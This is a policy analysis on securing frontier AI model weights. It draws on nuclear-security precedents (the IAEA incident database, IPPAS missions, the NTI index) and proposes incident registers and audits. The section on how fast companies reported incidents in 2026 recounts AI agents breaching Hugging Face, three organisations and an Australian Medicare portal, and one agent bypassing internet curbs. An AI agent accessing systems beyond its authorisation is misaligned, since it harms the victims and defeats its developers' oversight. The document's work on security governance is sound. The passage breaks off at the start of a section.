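Several existing laws already require AI companies to protect weights, but leave open how well. A baseline could fill that gap without a treaty.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What it requires for weights | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity, with a security goal for companies that sign the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
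| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework describing how the company secures unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US licences for chip exports | Decided case by case | Whatever conditions the Commerce Department sets | Depends on the violation, and the buyer may lose future supplies |

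The European arrangement is the closest to the nuclear one. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is about as vague as "appropriate effective" in Resolution 1540, but the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it set a security goal that names the attackers they will defend against, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show the Commission in another way that they comply with the Act.

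A March 2025 draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version leaves each company to set its own security goal, so two signatories can promise different levels of protection. If an international baseline specified a level for each category of model, the Commission could use it to judge whether a company's goal is adequate. The Act applies to any company that sells its model in the EU, wherever it stores the weights, but probably not to a model that a company uses only internally in another country.

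California's SB 53 applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They have to publish a framework, follow it and explain in it how they incorporate national and international standards. An international baseline would therefore become relevant in California as soon as it existed, although a company could explain its approach without meeting the baseline. New York's law is similar after changes negotiated by the governor. Congress could override both laws, and President Trump has asked it to do so.

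The penalties differ greatly. In the earlier example of a company that would have to spend $500 million a year on better defences, a $1 million fine would make almost no difference. A European fine of 3% on a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, although the company would also consider how likely it was to be fined.

### Security conditions on advanced chips

The nearest counterpart to the fuel sale is a sale of advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met security and reporting requirements. A broader rule from January 2025 would have set security standards for large foreign data centres and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The department announced the rule's withdrawal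 that May, two days before most companies would have had to comply.

Such conditions differ from one deal to the next. Officials can't require "protection at INFCIRC/225 level" for weights because nobody has written an equivalent document for them. With a baseline, a licence could require SL3 for Category II models and SL4 for Category I, and the buyer would know the terms before it started building. Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which supply essential parts of the chip industry, could use the same wording.

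The condition would have to cover more than the chips, because a thief can steal the weights without taking the hardware. The agreement should therefore apply to any dangerous model trained or run on the chips, just as a fuel agreement covers the plutonium that forms in the fuel. A government might accept this for an American model it hosts but object if the rule also covered a model built by its own researchers.

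The supplier would lose some influence after delivery, because chips work for years whereas a reactor soon needs new fuel. The supplier could deliver 35,000 chips in batches of 5,000 and check the buyer's security before each delivery. That would work on a buyer who wants the whole data centre, but it would do little to restrain one who only wants to run a stolen copy of a model, because the first batch would be more than enough.

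Conditions on cloud access are easier to enforce, because the provider keeps the machines and can disconnect a customer within minutes. But American export controls were written for goods that cross borders and apply less clearly to a customer who rents chips over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls. A provider could also put the baseline in its contracts, though it would hesitate to lose a customer worth billions of dollars a year.

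Suppliers can't impose security conditions on a country that makes what it needs. NTI estimates that the United States and Russia hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, and neither depends on a foreign supplier that could set conditions for guarding it. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated in the United States and China. Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips, and American export controls already keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers, so China wouldn't lose access to them by ignoring security conditions. If the United States offered those chips in return for better security, China might still refuse, because the offer would give American officials a reason to visit its data centres.

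American companies also need foreign suppliers, because most of their best chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines. Taiwan or the Netherlands could in theory demand better protection of American weights, but both rely on the United States for their defence and are unlikely to try.

Chip conditions would therefore be most useful in countries that buy American chips and host American models, such as the Gulf states. They would stop a company from moving its weights to a poorly guarded foreign data centre to save money. The security of models kept in the United States and China would still depend on each country's own law.

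## Reporting security incidents in confidence

Sites can learn from an attack on another site only if someone discloses it. Since 1995 the IAEA has collected governments' reports in the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), a confidential register of nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone "out of regulatory control", such as stolen uranium or a radioactive medical source discarded in a scrap bin.

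### How the database works

In the early 1990s police began to catch people smuggling nuclear material, and governments turned to the IAEA for help. Its Board of Governors asked for a database in March 1995, and that August the agency invited states to report incidents. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), a handbook for the officials who submit reports, describes how the system works.

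Membership is voluntary and open to states outside the IAEA. A fact sheet (IAEA, 2024) listed 145 members, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran, but not Egypt or North Korea.

Each member names an official as its national contact point. This person gathers information from the regulator, police, customs, hospitals and scrapyards, and sends the IAEA a form in two parts. Part 1 gives the date, place, type of incident and material, and whether anyone recovered the material. Part 2 describes what happened, such as how thieves got into a store, but omits suspects' names.

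The IAEA passes the whole form to the other members and to its own safeguards department and emergency centre, unless the reporting state restricts Part 2. Organisations such as INTERPOL receive only Part 1.

The IAEA encourages states to report incidents within 24 hours if possible but admits that this is "rarely accomplished". A laboratory may need weeks to identify the material, and police may not want to release details during an investigation. The IAEA has a separate round-the-clock website for emergencies, which the database was never meant to handle. States can report the most trivial incidents in quarterly batches.

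The IAEA sorts incidents by whether they had anything to do with trafficking or malicious use. These are the totals for 1993 to 2025:

| Group | Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Typical incidents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | Smuggling, attempted sales, fraud with fake uranium | 359 | 8% |
| II | Unclear | Missing sources, most thefts | 1,120 | 24% |
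| III | Absent or unlikely | Illegal dumping, contaminated scrap metal | 3,147 | 68% |

A theft can belong in any of the groups. Suppose thieves steal a van without knowing that it has a radioactive gauge in the back. The state might first put the case in Group II, then move it to Group III if the thieves abandon the gauge, or to Group I if they try to sell it.

### What the totals measure

The IAEA's latest figures, released in March 2026, include 730 thefts and attempted thefts, almost 55% of them during authorised transport, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In the past decade the share was nearly 70%. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the material has not been recovered in more than 59% of the roughly 400 transport cases. These figures are another reason to guard any encrypted drive that carries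 weights between data centres.

Most of the stolen or lost items are radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which thieves may want for their resale or scrap value. By the end of 2023, states had linked 4% of thefts to trafficking and ruled it out for about 9%. The motive for the other 87% was unknown. Fourteen percent of all incidents involved nuclear material, and the last one with kilograms of weapons-usable material was in 1994.

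The yearly totals depend partly on how diligently governments report, so a rise can reflect better reporting. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents. It also traced a jump in 2006 to one country that had changed its reporting practice.

### From a Georgian arrest to a public summary

In June 2003 Georgian authorities arrested Garik Dadaian, an Armenian, as he tried to smuggle highly enriched uranium into the country. Civil Georgia reported the amount as 180 grams.

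Under the IAEA's model, border guards who seize uranium inform the regulator and the police, and a laboratory measures its enrichment. The contact point agrees with the police on what to release and fills in the form. The IAEA gives the case a reference number and notifies the other members, so a country that has lost similar uranium can compare the details.

The public gets much less information. The IAEA's *Nuclear Trafficking Latest Statistics Released*, which covers 121 incidents that countries reported for 2004, mentions only one case since 2003 involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the one from June 2003. The dataset the IAEA now publishes is even less detailed, with one row per year giving the IAEA's count for each group and the total.

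Georgian officers seized highly enriched uranium again in February 2006, in a sting operation, but the IAEA received Georgia's report only after the Associated Press had published the story in January 2007. The AP had put the amount at about 100 grams. Georgia's report, which the IAEA then made public, put it at 79.5 grams at 89% enrichment. The case also appeared in the yearly summary, according to UN News' *UN atomic watchdog agency reports cases of illegal trafficking in nuclear materials*.

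In 2010 two Armenians carried more uranium of almost the same enrichment into Georgia by train, in a lead-lined cigarette packet, and tried to sell it to an undercover agent. They said they got it from Dadaian. Evidence in all three cases pointed to a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia. Investigators can connect such cases only if someone has kept the details of a seizure for years, which is a good reason to have a register.

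### Why states report

A state that joins the database can read everyone else's reports. Non-members may send reports but can't see any. Members can use what they learn to update their threat assessments, and the IAEA analyses the data for trends.

States risk little by reporting. No state may publish another's data without its consent. The IAEA treats the reports as "restricted", its label for information whose release could harm the agency's interests and cause "inconvenience and embarrassment". A report to the database doesn't lead to a fine or a security inspection, and members don't promise to report.

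Reporting an incident in confidence doesn't release a state from its other duties, such as accounting for nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA moved the database from its safeguards department to its nuclear security office in 2003, but the safeguards department still receives the reports, so a government that worries about inspectors may restrict Part 2 or not report at all. The protection also applies only between states, so a hospital that loses a radioactive source can still be fined by its own regulator and may be tempted not to report the loss.

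### What the database misses

Only 34 of the 145 members reported anything in 2025. Many of the other 111 probably had little to report, but the database doesn't distinguish members that had no incidents from those that chose not to report them.

States also leave some serious cases unreported. In a separate count of smuggling cases up to about 2004, Zaitseva and Steinhausler found 25 highly credible incidents involving weapons-usable material. States had confirmed 17 of them to the IAEA. Officials had publicly acknowledged the other eight but had not reported them to the agency, for reasons the two researchers didn't know.

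Some gaps in reporting have ordinary causes. The police may tell only the courts about a case, so the contact point never hears of it. Undercover officers expose many attempted sales, but sales between criminals mostly go undetected, so the IAEA can't estimate the size of the black market. Governments also lose track of material when they lose territory. Zaitseva and Steinhausler mention a cache of 90% enriched uranium that reportedly disappeared from a research centre in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, during fighting in the 1990s.

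The database also excludes security failures in which nobody tried to take material, though it does count attempted thefts that fail. The Y-12 break-in would fall outside it, although guards everywhere could learn from it. So would a camera that was broken for six months without any thief exploiting it. The database is therefore little help to a plant manager who wants to know which defences tend to fail.

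### How fast AI companies reported in 2026

No AI company has had to report a publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights, so there is no direct evidence of how companies would behave. The closest evidence comes from several cases in 2026 in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, accessed computer systems they were not supposed to. These cases were not thefts of weights, but they show how long it takes for news of an incident to reach the people it affects.

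| Case | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on July 20 | 3 to 5 days, then 7 to 9 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | During tests dating back to April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30 | Up to about 4 months |
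| An agent gains access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September | 2 to 4 months |
| An OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | September 20 | OpenAI reported it by September 25 | 5 days at most |

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. METR counted about 700 agents that took part. If a company can take a week to notice an attack by that many of its own agents, it could easily take longer to notice one careful thief.

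Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates for the Anthropic case. The tests were misconfigured, so the models were working on real networks. The September case, covered in the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), came to light much faster, perhaps because OpenAI was by then watching its agents more closely.

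The Medicare case matters most for an international baseline because the victim was a government. The Australian government went at least nine weeks without knowing that an AI agent had been inside the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. If the agent had got in through a software flaw, criminals could have used the same flaw throughout that time.

The two dates don't show whether the company was slow to notice or slow to tell anyone, and the remedies are different. Suppose a company finds a breach after 80 days and reports it 5 days later. A rule requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would cut the total from 85 days to 81, while better monitoring might cut it by two months. A register should therefore record when an incident happened, when the company noticed it, and when it told the victim and the government.

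Governments also need to know whom to warn in other countries. The IAEA recommends that states warn any other state that a loss of nuclear material could affect, and it has a list of contact points they can use. AI has no such list, so if American companies reported incidents to an American agency, the agency would have to find out whom to call in Australia, for example.

### Channels that already exist

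The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies that face similar attacks have good reason to share what they learn. But the members are also competitors, and a company that has had its best model stolen may not want the others to know. Governments and developers outside the Forum would not necessarily hear about the theft.

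In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, the president told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, check that they are real and help distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service gives July 2, 2026, as the deadline for forming it. The clearinghouse could handle the flaw a thief used to reach model weights, but its task does not cover the theft itself.

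California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary, much as the IAEA does. New York's similar law will require reports within 72 hours.

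The weakness of the Californian law is that unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an entire model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it under that heading. The Medicare access would probably not have qualified either, unless the agent had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

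Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter system for the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. For instance, the company might claim that the model can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. An agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant companies to improve their security.

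Ortega models this on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, arguing that AI may soon resemble them because a single disaster could kill thousands of people in a short time. Its most useful feature is its definition of an incident, which covers near misses that the IAEA's database mostly leaves out. If a company's argument that its model is safe relies on filters that work only while the weights are on its own servers, a nearly successful theft of the weights weakens that argument, and the company has to report it.

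Under this definition, a company that makes fewer or vaguer claims will also have fewer incidents, so the agency would have to reject weak documents before release. Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released models, though he notes that it could extend to internal use. As written, it would miss the theft of an unreleased model, which may be the most valuable target.

| Channel | Who has to report | Does it cover an attempted theft of weights? | Deadline |
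|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody, but members agree to share | If the member chooses to share it | None |
| US clearinghouse | Nobody | Only the software flaw | None |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Only if someone is killed or injured | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | If the breach is serious | 5 days |
| Ortega's proposal | Providers of released frontier models | If it weakens a claim in the company's argument | 24 hours |

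### What a register of attempted weight thefts would record

None of these channels would give governments a shared picture of who is trying to steal weights and how. Such a picture could help companies a great deal. Suppose a spy agency uses the same altered software tool against five developers, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it on its own. If the first to notice warns the others, each developer's chance of finding out rises to 67%, assuming the five chances are independent and the warning comes in time.

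The register would need a reporting threshold, because large companies block thousands of clumsy attacks a day. An incident could qualify once an intruder has a working login or running code on a system that can read the weights, or once an employee tries to export them without approval. The register should also include serious security failures that nobody exploited, such as a traffic limit that was accidentally off for a week. The IAEA's two-part form would suit these reports.

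| Part 1, for all participating governments | Part 2, for governments that the reporting state chooses |
|---|---|
| Dates of the incident, its discovery and each warning | A full account of what happened |
| Category of the model | Accounts, software and equipment the attacker used |
| Type of route, such as a stolen login, a bribed employee or altered hardware | How the company noticed |
| How far the attacker got, and how much of the file left | Who the company suspects |
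| Whether the attacker still has access | Weaknesses that the company has not yet repaired |

Letting the reporting state choose who reads Part 2 would be a change from the nuclear form, which lets a state restrict that part but is otherwise meant for every member. Most members of the IAEA's database want smugglers caught, but some members of an AI register might employ the thieves, and a report on how a company noticed an intruder would help them avoid detection next time. The reporting state could also delay Part 1 until the company had shut the intruder out.

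The reporting form could use the IAEA's three groups, with attempts aimed at the weights in Group I, intrusions of unclear purpose in Group II, and accidents in Group III. Most entries would probably begin in Group II, as thefts of radioactive sources do, because an intruder looking for customer data may start the same way as one looking for weights. The outsiders' use of Mythos Preview through the contractor's login would count as misuse of a model unless they had gone on to look for the weights.

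The register would be too slow for an emergency. If someone stole a complete copy of a Category I model, the company's government would have to warn others within hours, through a system like the IAEA's emergency website.

### Who would run it

The Frontier Model Forum has the technical knowledge to run an incident register, but outsiders would then depend on the goodwill of its member companies. A regulator can legally require reports, but companies may fear that each report will become evidence against them. An intelligence agency could compare reports with what it knows about foreign hackers, but its involvement would make foreign customers uneasy.

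American aviation offers a compromise. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. The regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they reported within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A country could similarly place its AI register in an office separate from the regulator, with security-cleared staff.

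Reporting to that office should be compulsory, because voluntary reporting has left the nuclear database with too many gaps. In return, the regulator could agree not to fine a company based on its own report. The regulator could still punish failures that its inspectors found, so that a careless company couldn't escape punishment just by filing a report. It should also punish concealment heavily, so that companies don't decide they are better off staying silent.

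Each country's office would then forward its reports to a small international secretariat. The IAEA has no mandate for AI, so governments would have to create this body or give the job to an existing one. Membership could start with the countries that host frontier models and expand as others named contact points. A member with no incidents in a given year should still report that, so the secretariat can distinguish this from a failure to report.

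The public summary would need more care than the nuclear one because readers could more easily identify who was involved. When the IAEA reports that three incidents in 2024 probably involved trafficking or malicious use, few readers could guess where they happened. But there are perhaps ten frontier AI developers in the world. If the summary listed "one attempted theft, Category I, insider", journalists would call all ten and might identify the company within a day. The secretariat could publish only totals that cover two or three years, or wait until the stolen or threatened model was obsolete, which might take less than a year at the pace of recent open-weight releases.

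## Checking confidential security from outside

Incident reports show which defences have already failed. Finding weak defences before they fail requires someone to examine them and keep most of what they see secret. In nuclear security, a government can invite foreign experts to examine its defences in confidence. Outsiders without an invitation can still grade what governments publish.

### Inviting foreign experts

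Governments that want an outside review of their nuclear security can request a mission from the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The IAEA assembles a team of specialists, often from other countries' regulators, to compare the country's security with the Convention and INFCIRC/225. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service* dates the first missions, to Bulgaria and Slovenia, to 1996. By the 100th mission, in Zambia, teams had reviewed 60 countries.

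A British nuclear security inspector led a 12-day mission to Bangladesh, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The other seven members were an IAEA employee and experts from Australia, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States. The team visited the Rooppur power station while it was under construction, and the Russian expert came from the country supplying its reactors. The team in Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security* came entirely from Europe and North America. The IAEA agrees the membership with the host, so the host can keep out experts from a country it distrusts.

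The host also decides how much to show. A mission can cover up to five subjects: the country's laws and institutions, its nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive sources, and computer security. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Switzerland was the first country to have all five reviewed, and it reached that point only at its follow-up mission. The programme deals with civilian sites. When the United States hosted a mission in 2013, the team went to a research reactor in Maryland, where it could learn little about how well the country guards its weapons plants.

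In twelve days, the team can read the regulations, question officials and walk around one or two sites, but it can't plan and run a serious mock attack. Although it can notice a blind spot in a fence, it mostly has to rely on the host's account of how the guards behave at night.

The team then writes a report for the host, with recommendations where the country falls short of the guidance, suggestions for smaller improvements, and good practices that others could copy. The IAEA keeps the report confidential, and the host decides who else may read it. A few governments have published edited versions. The IAEA has published only good practices, collecting 100 of them from 100 missions in *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*. Other countries can learn from the collection what works, but not which weaknesses the teams keep finding.

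Nobody can make a country accept the advice. In the programme's 25th year, the IAEA counted 96 missions, made up of 74 full reviews and 22 follow-ups to see what the host had done since the last visit. More than two-thirds of the full reviews had not yet led to a follow-up, though some were too recent to need one.

In its paper on the revision of INFCIRC/225, NTI found that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had asked for a review mission in the past five years, or roughly 17 countries if the total is about 50. Revision 5 does not mention these missions, and NTI wants the new text to recommend them. The countries that invite reviewers probably include many that expect a good report. The programme is therefore more useful for improving security in willing countries than for finding the countries with the worst security.

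### How NTI scores a country

NTI does not need a country's invitation to rank it in the Nuclear Security Index. The first edition, in January 2012, covered 176 countries, and Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012) gives the results for the 32 that had weapons-usable material. Australia, Hungary and the Czech Republic ranked highest, and North Korea, Pakistan and Iran ranked lowest. The seventh edition came out in September 2026.

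That edition has three rankings, which NTI explains in its account of the method:

- 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, on how they protect it from theft
- 154 countries and areas with less than that or none, on how they support the worldwide effort against theft
- 48 countries and areas with nuclear facilities, on how they protect them from sabotage.

A country can appear in both the first and third rankings. They are separate because a country with one power reactor and no plutonium has nothing worth stealing for a bomb but is still a serious target for sabotage.

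Researchers at Economist Enterprise, NTI's partner, search laws, government websites, academic work and the news for answers to a long list of questions. Many of the questions are about whether a country has a particular rule, such as one requiring nuclear workers to report suspicious behaviour. The answers contribute to scores from 0 to 100 in up to five categories, and NTI weights the categories to get a total.

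For example, using invented weights and scores, an imaginary country in the first ranking meets 24 of the 40 equally weighted questions in its security category, which gives it 60 out of 100. The government then adopts four new rules, on reporting suspicious behaviour, repeated vetting, yearly computer security assessments and yearly exercises with the police. The country now meets 28 questions, which raises its score to 70. Its parliament also ratifies the amended Convention.

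| Category | Weight | Score before | Score after | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities of material and number of sites | 15% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Security and control measures | 35% | 60 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Global norms, such as treaties and pledges | 15% | 80 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | 20% | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Risk environment, such as corruption and armed conflict | 15% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
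| Total | 100% | 61.5 | 66.5 | 5 |

The country's score rises by five points as soon as the new rules exist, before guards do anything differently. The rules will probably change what happens at its sites eventually.

### The latest results

The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026) that the United States fell from 76 to 66. This record fall came after the White House issued orders to reorganise the nuclear regulator and the government cut about 10% of its staff. Russia fell seven points to 47, partly because it had produced about four more tonnes of weapons-usable material since 2023. Iran scored 31, and North Korea came last with 25.

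By contrast, the United Arab Emirates' score for security measures rose from 66 to 86, and it came fourth of 48 in the sabotage ranking. Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking* (2026) attributes the rise to stricter requirements for protecting facilities, computer security and vetting. NTI's description of the method also mentions military attacks on the country's Barakah power station. A country can tighten its rules while a neighbour attacks its reactors, so fourth place does not mean that Barakah was the fourth-safest site in the world.

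### What the score leaves out

NTI has said since the first edition of its Nuclear Security Index that it does not assess security at individual sites. The information needed to do that is secret. The index instead scores rules, treaties, pledges, institutions and surroundings, which help explain why security is good or bad but can't establish which it is.

Joan Rohlfing, NTI's president, unintentionally gave an example when she launched the 2014 edition. She mentioned news that guards at an important British nuclear weapons site had been missing patrols because they were asleep (Rohlfing, 2014). Britain presumably had rules against this, so a researcher reading British law would have given it full marks for patrols even while guards were missing them.

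An outside assessment can also underrate a country's security. In its notes on the 2026 results, NTI (2026) reports that 33 of 50 countries and areas "conduct" joint exercises between a site's guards and outside forces such as the police, but explains that this figure counts those that *require* them. It lists France among the countries with no requirement, though French plants may still hold such exercises and do them well.

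Counting rules is still useful, because anyone can check whether a rule is missing, and a missing rule is a warning sign. NTI found that 26 of the 50 countries require employees to report suspicious activity, and only 12 require a yearly computer security assessment at sites. Since 2023, only Finland and Switzerland have begun to require yearly joint exercises. Some operators may do these things voluntarily, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

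Governments have several reasons to object to their scores, one being that they lose points for things their security officials can't change. In 2012 the United States came thirteenth, and would have come second but for its large number of nuclear sites. NTI answers that the ranking is about the risk of theft, and more material at more sites gives thieves more opportunities. That is fair, but the ranking then mixes how well a country guards its plutonium with how much it has. Getting rid of the material is better than any score, and Hungary and the Czech Republic, both near the top in 2012, later dropped out of the list by removing nearly all of theirs.

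A government with strict but classified rules may look as if it has none. NTI shows governments their draft results so that they can correct mistakes, but it reports that only 26 of the 49 it invited took part for the 2023 edition. The Index probably underrates some of the other 23. A government may also complain that NTI changes the questions between editions, as it did in 2026 for computer security. NTI rescores earlier editions with the new questions so that a country's change over time reflects its own actions, but the new method can still move a country up or down the table.

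There is little evidence that governments change their laws to score better on the NTI Index. Australia improved its score in 2014 by reducing its stock of nuclear material and ratifying an international agreement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014). It might well have done both anyway, since the Nuclear Security Summits were under way. The Emirates' regulator publicly welcomed its result, so it cares how it ranks, but it didn't credit the Index for its new rules.

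For the 2023 edition, NTI attributed higher scores among poorer countries without weapons-usable material partly to ten new ratifications of the amended Convention. A ministry can arrange a ratification with some paperwork. The median score of countries that have such material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall since the Index began. If the Index puts pressure on governments, the pressure seems too weak to matter in the countries that have the material.

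### Grading AI companies

Similar indexes already exist for AI companies, although most of them pay little attention to theft. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an AI Safety Index in July 2025 that graded seven companies in six areas, including safety frameworks and governance but not security. Anthropic did best, with a C+. AI Lab Watch, a website that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, did grade security, using public information.

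An index of this kind could ask questions that companies can answer without helping a thief. Does the company name the attackers it aims to stop? Must two people approve every export of the weights? Has an outside team tried to steal them in the past year, and did the company promise to tell its government if someone succeeded? A company that answered no to the last question would be easy to criticise.

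Such an index would have NTI's weakness in a worse form. NTI can read national laws, which courts can enforce, but someone grading an AI company would rely mostly on the company's own blog posts and policies. A company that describes its security well could earn a high grade while its staff ignore an alarm that goes off forty times a night, and a more careful company that publishes little, perhaps on its security team's advice, might get a low one.

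Graders could reduce this problem by giving a company few points for describing its defences and many for having a named outsider confirm them. Similarly, in its 2023 edition, NTI gave Belarus and Britain higher scores for international assurances because they had hosted peer reviews. NTI could count the visits without seeing the reports. But a grader who only counts visits would score a two-day tour the same as a two-month attempted break-in, so graders would also have to consider how long the outsiders stayed and what they were allowed to try.

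The graders' independence also matters. NTI launched the 2026 Index jointly with a British government department, although Britain is one of the countries it ranks. This doesn't mean NTI was lenient, but an AI index launched at a developer's headquarters would meet more suspicion.

### Auditors and the White House accord

An auditor can examine confidential information that isn't available for an index. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

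The arrangement resembles the rules for company accounts. Managers maintain internal controls, an outside firm checks them, and a committee of the board hears the result. The accounting system can fail when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, because it can pick a lenient one. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years. An AI accord without similar safeguards would depend on each company wanting to hear bad news, and could produce ratings as flattering as Y-12's.

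Illinois's SB 315 provides for external audits of frontier AI developers under state law, which the state can enforce. Any auditor needs a standard to audit against. If that standard is the company's own security policy, the auditor can only confirm that the company follows it, and a company that promised only to stop amateurs could pass. An international baseline would help more here than almost anywhere else, because the auditor could then report whether a company meets SL3 or SL4.

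An auditor working under state law would also lack the secret part of the threat description. A private firm auditing under Illinois law can test a company against RAND's public classes of attacker, but it can't learn from the federal government, for example, which network switch a foreign service is currently tampering with. Federal auditors, or private ones with federal clearance, would have to cover the secret threats.

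### Evaluators who stay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a closer form of outside checking in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to having them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

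An evaluator who works at a company all year can see brief failures as they happen. Suppose the company accidentally switches off its traffic limit for one week in the year. An auditor who visits for two weeks has only about a 6% chance of being there on any day of the lapse. The auditor might find it later in the logs, if the company keeps them and nobody has edited them. The year-round evaluator can also see whether the engineer on duty reads the alarms.

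Similarly, the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. It reassigns them after several years because inspectors who see plant staff every day find it hard to write damaging reports about them. Embedded evaluators at an AI company would face the same pressure, perhaps more strongly if they hoped to be hired there later. A baseline could limit their stay to two years and bar them from working for the company for a year or two afterwards.

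Evaluators usually test how models behave, but checking how a company protects its weights takes different skills. Someone who can test whether a model can design a pathogen may know nothing about network security. The companies' pledges would therefore help prevent theft only if some of the evaluators were security specialists with access to the systems that hold the weights.

### Who could be cleared

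The security of model weights can be checked without access to the weights. A tester can try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size, and an auditor can read the list of people with access and the settings of the traffic limit. This makes security audits less dangerous than tests of the model, which may require the weights. But an auditor who learns where the defences are weakest is still a target for bribery, and needs the same vetting as the company's own engineers.

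Government specialists are the obvious candidates to test a company's security because they often have clearance already and know what foreign spies do. But they work for a government that may want to use the company's models, which would worry foreign customers. Private security firms are easier for customers to accept, but they sell other services to the same companies and won't want to offend them. A mixed team would help, with private testers doing most of the work and a few cleared officials adding the secret attack methods. The regulator should choose the team, and the company should pay the regulator for it.

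Nuclear security reviewers are often peers from elsewhere. The AI equivalents would be engineers from rival developers, who understand these systems best. On a site visit, however, they would see their competitor's training methods, so they could probably advise on the general design but shouldn't enter the building.

The audit team's notes would be an excellent target for spies. A firm that audits all the leading developers would hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses at every one of them, which a spy might prefer to any single company's files. Auditors should therefore write and store their reports on the audited company's protected systems, and take out only a short summary that somebody has checked.

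Among allies, foreign reviewers could work much as they do on IPPAS missions. An American company might accept two British specialists and one Japanese specialist for two weeks, with the American government's consent. The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to admit each other's officials. IPPAS never had to solve this problem, because countries choose whether to request a mission and can ask to replace a proposed reviewer.

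### A summary that is safe to publish

American nuclear law offers a precedent. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to test each power plant's security at least every three years, including with mock attacks, and to report the results to Congress every year in a classified and an unclassified version. The public learns how many exercises the NRC held and how many revealed problems, but not how the mock attackers got in. If inspectors find a serious weakness, they stay until the plant has a temporary fix, so the public version does not alert thieves to a weakness they could still exploit.

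The same split could work for weights:

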